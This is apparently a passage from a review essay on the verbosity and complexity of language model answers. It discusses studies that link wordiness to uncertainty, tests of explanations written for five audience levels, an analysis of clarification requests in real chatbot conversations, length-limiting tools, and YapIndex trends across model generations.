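YapBench's questions are easy, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain much of the excess. On harder questions, models may write more because they are unsure. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) tested this in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* with 14 models and five sets of questions, most of them about long documents. Every correct answer had at most three words, and they told the models to be as concise as possible and use a single phrase if they could.

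The study measures how often a model's answers exceed three tokens, and counts those answers as wordy. This is a crude measure of excess length. The limit is strict enough that "Pig, donkey, rabbit" counted as wordy when the right answer was "Bunny costumes". The other wordy answers repeated the question, added details or formatting, or were vague, such as "It is very large" in reply to a question about a dataset's size.

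Every model gave some wordy answers on every set of questions. The abstract gives GPT-4's rate of wordy answers as 50.4 per cent, but this is GPT-4o's result on one set. GPT-4o's average over all five sets was 29.4 per cent.

Wordy answers were also worse. Zhang and colleagues scored each answer by the share of the reference answer's words it contained. This measure favours longer answers, but concise answers still scored 12 percentage points higher on average. There were exceptions, such as Claude 3 Haiku, whose wordy answers scored 9 points higher on one set.

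The researchers then measured uncertainty in four models. For the three open models, they used perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns low probabilities to the tokens it writes. For the fourth, they measured how much repeated answers to the same question varied. Uncertainty rose with answer length in all four.

Their explanation is that if no informative first token has a high probability, the model may start with a safe one, such as a word from the question. The sentence can't grammatically end there, so the answer has to continue.

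Difficult questions could also make answers longer and worse, without uncertainty causing the length. In an experiment that gives some evidence on this, Zhang and colleagues first put each question to the small model Mistral 7B and passed it to GPT-4o only if Mistral's answer was wordy. The final answer was therefore wordy only if both models gave wordy answers to the same question.

On average, 16.2 per cent of questions drew wordy answers from both models. If the two models' wordy answers had been unrelated, multiplying their separate rates on each set would give about 15.1 per cent. A question that drew a wordy answer from one model was only slightly more likely than others to draw one from the other. Questions that are hard for both models therefore can't explain much of the wordiness, although a question may still be hard for one and easy for the other.

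All of these models are now old, but the study is still useful because it identifies a possible cause of long answers other than a reward for length.

### Explanations requested at five levels

Complexity is harder to control than length. Besides their slider experiment with 16 people, Panigrahi and August tested in June 2026 whether models can write the same explanation at several levels of complexity. For each of 98 scientific questions with expert-written answers, they used a single prompt to ask a model for five versions, aimed at a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher.

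The test covers both length and complexity. A model succeeds on a measure if that measure increases from each of the five levels to the next. The table shows how often models succeeded on length (in characters), jargon (as a percentage of words) and information (as the number of separate facts).

| Model | Length | Jargon | Information | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 5% | 32% | 3% |
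| GPT-5 mini | 77% | 13% | 14% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 33% | 43% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | 87% | 46% | 33% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 99% | 18% | 24% | 6% |

Length nearly always rose with the requested level, while jargon and information often fell at one or more steps. If each of the four steps were a coin toss, all four would go up only about 6 per cent of the time, so Panigrahi and August are too harsh in describing a rate of 51 per cent in a related test as close to chance. Most of the jargon and information rates are well above 6 per cent, but GPT-5.1's jargon rate is not.

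The share of jargon rose in 88 to 100 per cent of cases between the college student and the junior PhD student. The models had more trouble between the postdoctoral and senior researchers, where it rose in 28 per cent of cases for GPT-5.1 and 77 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. GPT-5.1 therefore usually gave the senior researcher a smaller share of jargon than the postdoctoral researcher.

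Part of this may be because jargon is measured as a share of all words, so a longer version can contain more technical terms and still have a lower percentage. The number of facts is a plain count, but it also fell, or in a few cases stayed the same, in 16 to 43 per cent of single steps. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used a longer passage at level 4 to explain in plain words a term it had left unexplained at level 3.

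Models did better when the audiences were further apart, from a child to an expert. With these audiences, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning used more jargon at every step for 80 per cent of questions, compared with 46 per cent for the original audiences. GPT-5.1 still did so for only 18 per cent. A larger test with 459 questions and the original audiences gave results similar to those in the table.

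It is not clear how large a change has to be for readers to notice it. In the slider experiment, where GPT-5 mini wrote the answers, 10 of the 16 participants wanted the levels to be more distinct.

### Clarification requests in real conversations

Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, measured the length and complexity of answers in ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini conversations from July to October 2025. People in the United States had agreed to share these conversations for payment. The researchers split long chat histories by topic and trained a classifier to find conversations about finance and health. They found about 43,100 finance conversations from 1,745 people and about 41,500 health conversations from 1,558 people.

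They looked for two signs that a user was having difficulty:

- Repeated prompts: the user writes something very similar to an earlier prompt, which a program detects by comparing the words.
- Clarification requests: the user indicates that an answer was confusing, for example with "I don't get your answer". A small language model, trained on labelled messages, finds these.

The second detector did very well on a test sample, but the labelled data included messages written by GPT-5.5, which may be easier to classify than real ones.

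For each conversation, Wang and colleagues measured the average number of words per answer, Flesch Reading Ease, formatting, vocabulary variety and information density. They defined information density as the number of nouns, verbs and adjectives divided by the number of other words. This differs from the measure of facts per word introduced earlier, and a text that repeats the same nouns can score highly on it. They used only the part of the conversation before the first sign of difficulty, so that the user's reaction could not affect the measurements.

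A logistic regression then related these features to each sign of difficulty. It controlled for the topic, the user's goal, the length and readability of the prompts, and whether the assistant was ChatGPT or Gemini. It also accounted for multiple conversations from the same user.

Longer answers were not generally associated with more difficulty. In finance, the odds of a repeated prompt were about a quarter lower for every extra 100 words (an odds ratio of 0.997 per word). But the analysis did not control for the number of prompts in a conversation, and each additional prompt is another chance for repetition. If short answers are more common in long conversations, this could explain some of the association.

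For clarification requests in finance, the link with length depended on the other features of the answer:

| Answers | Clarification requests as answers get longer |
|---|---|
| Low information density | Fewer |
| High information density | More |
| Hard to read by the Flesch formula | Fewer |
| Easy to read by the Flesch formula | More |

The result for density makes sense if extra words help explain simple material but become tiring when every sentence is dense. The result for readability is more surprising. Wang and colleagues suggest that a long text with short words and sentences can still be demanding because the reader may have to connect many ideas, which the readability formula doesn't measure.

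The lines for low and high information density cross at about 150 to 200 words. Wang and colleagues warn against treating this as a general threshold, and it is not a recommended maximum length. In the regression, the effect of density is b₁ + b₂L, where L is the answer's length and b₁ and b₂ are estimated coefficients. The lines cross where this effect is zero, at L = −b₁/b₂. The estimate of b₁ was not significantly different from zero, so the true crossing point could be far from 150 words.

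Neither of these two patterns was statistically significant in the health conversations. In both fields, though, a more varied vocabulary in shorter answers went with fewer repeated prompts, and this advantage shrank as answers got longer.

The odds of a clarification request also varied with the user's goal. In finance, they were about 2.6 times as high in conversations where people were trying to learn something, and about 0.75 times as high in those with a simple request for a fact. Someone learning about pensions probably gets longer answers than someone checking an exchange rate, and is more likely to be confused whatever the length.

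Clarification requests also miss readers who misunderstand an answer without realising it, because those readers have no reason to ask. The experiments with readers showed that people can be confident in a wrong explanation. Wang and colleagues cite a more direct measure from an experiment by Friedman and colleagues (2026), in which people spotted errors in the AI's reasoning more accurately with medium-length explanations than with shorter or longer ones when that reasoning was wrong.

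### Settings, instructions and plug-ins

Developers and users can change the length of answers without retraining a model. Borisov and colleagues note that some models have explicit controls for verbosity or reasoning. A verbosity setting is meant to change the answer's length, while a reasoning setting mainly affects how much reasoning the model does before answering.

Where there is no such setting, people rely on instructions. IT Brew's *How keeping LLM responses short can boost your AI plans* describes Caveman, a plug-in that limits a model's replies to the essentials. A typical reply is "Authenticate API. Include API key in Authorization header." Julius Brussee made it after noticing how many tokens Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, used on pleasantries, hedging and transitions. Developers at OpenAI, Nvidia and GitHub use tools of this kind, according to a 404 Media report that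 IT Brew cites.

Companies can also set a hard limit on output length. Mridul Nagpal, co-founder of the engineering firm Krazimo, told IT Brew that his company limits some steps of an automated process to 2,000 tokens. A hard limit controls cost more reliably than an instruction, but it can cut off an answer before the important part. For narrow questions, such as whether an insurance claim breaks an agreement, Krazimo may replace open chat with a process that extracts specific fields from the claim.

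Brady Lewis, who leads AI work at the marketing consultancy Marketri, restricts output for routine reports but not for critical or strategic tasks, where he wants suggestions and details. His caution is consistent with Giskard's finding that requests for brevity can make answers less reliable. Caveman removes hedging along with pleasantries, but hedging is sometimes a sign to the user that an answer may be wrong.

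IT Brew gives no measurements of how much these methods save or whether they affect accuracy. The models Zhang and colleagues tested often used more than three tokens in their answers even when clearly told to be concise, so instructions alone may not keep answers short.

### Length across model generations

Borisov and colleagues compared the YapIndex with release dates for 57 models and found a slight upward trend, with a correlation of 0.21. Release date accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation. If there were no real trend, a correlation at least this far from zero would still occur about 12 per cent of the time, so the data do not establish that models are getting wordier.

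The histories of individual product lines differ, as the next table shows. It again uses the versions without optional reasoning.

| Product line | YapIndex, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's main models | GPT-3.5 Turbo 23, GPT-4 51, GPT-4 Turbo 253, GPT-4o 167, GPT-4.1 168, GPT-5 101, GPT-5.1 112, GPT-5.2 87 |
| Claude Sonnet | 3.5: 200, 4.5: 285 |
| Claude Haiku | 3.5: 401, 4.5: 333 |
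| Gemini Pro | 2.5: 540, 3: 226 |
| Gemini Flash | 2.0: 327, 2.5: 211, 3: 339 |
| GLM | 4.5: 1,427, 4.6: 931, 4.7: 66 |

OpenAI's models became much wordier up to GPT-4 Turbo and have since become more concise. The GLM models went from last place to fourth within two versions. A developer can evidently change this behaviour quickly, and a single trend line across all companies does not show these changes.

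These figures date from January 2026, so they do not cover GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's HealthBench results, described earlier, include GPT-5.6 Sol but cover only health prompts. On those prompts, average length rose from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then fell to its lowest level with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The trend is different for total output, which includes hidden reasoning. *The Price of Progress* (2025) notes that recent models, especially reasoning models, use more tokens, so they can cost more overall even when each token is cheaper. But newer models may need fewer tokens to reach a given score. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post that credits the research organisation Epoch AI, compares two models that both scored about 27 per cent on a set of university-level maths problems. OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens at high reasoning effort, and GPT-5.2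 used 5 million at low effort eight months later. The comparison is rough, because the figures are second-hand and the effort settings differ. It is also a poor guide to the length of visible answers, because most of the tokens were probably reasoning.

### Possible causes of a long average

A high average answer length does not prove that training rewarded length. The same model could average 300 words per answer in one product and 150 in another because the first has more users who ask for essays, or because its app adds a hidden instruction to be thorough.

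Wang and colleagues found that the odds of a repeated prompt were about four times as high in Gemini conversations as in ChatGPT conversations, even after statistical controls. They do not treat this difference as a comparison of the models' quality, because people chose which assistant to use and Gemini accounted for only about 3,000 of the 84,600 conversations.

YapBench removes differences between users by sending every model the same prompts. It also leaves out the system prompt, the instructions a developer normally places before the user's message. Default settings can still differ between models. In reply to the prompt "1", Olmo 3.1 wrote only "How can I help you? Ask me anything!" Its reasoning referred to a system prompt that contained that exact greeting as an example. Either the company hosting the model had added that system prompt or the model had made it up.

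Even with identical prompts and settings, comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4 Turbo would not isolate the effect of preference training, because the models may differ in size, training text and example answers as well as in the preferences used to train them. Borisov and colleagues say only that the extra text in answers to factual questions is consistent with training that favours length. To attribute the extra text to that training, researchers would need to test the same model just before and just after the preference stage, with the same prompts and settings.
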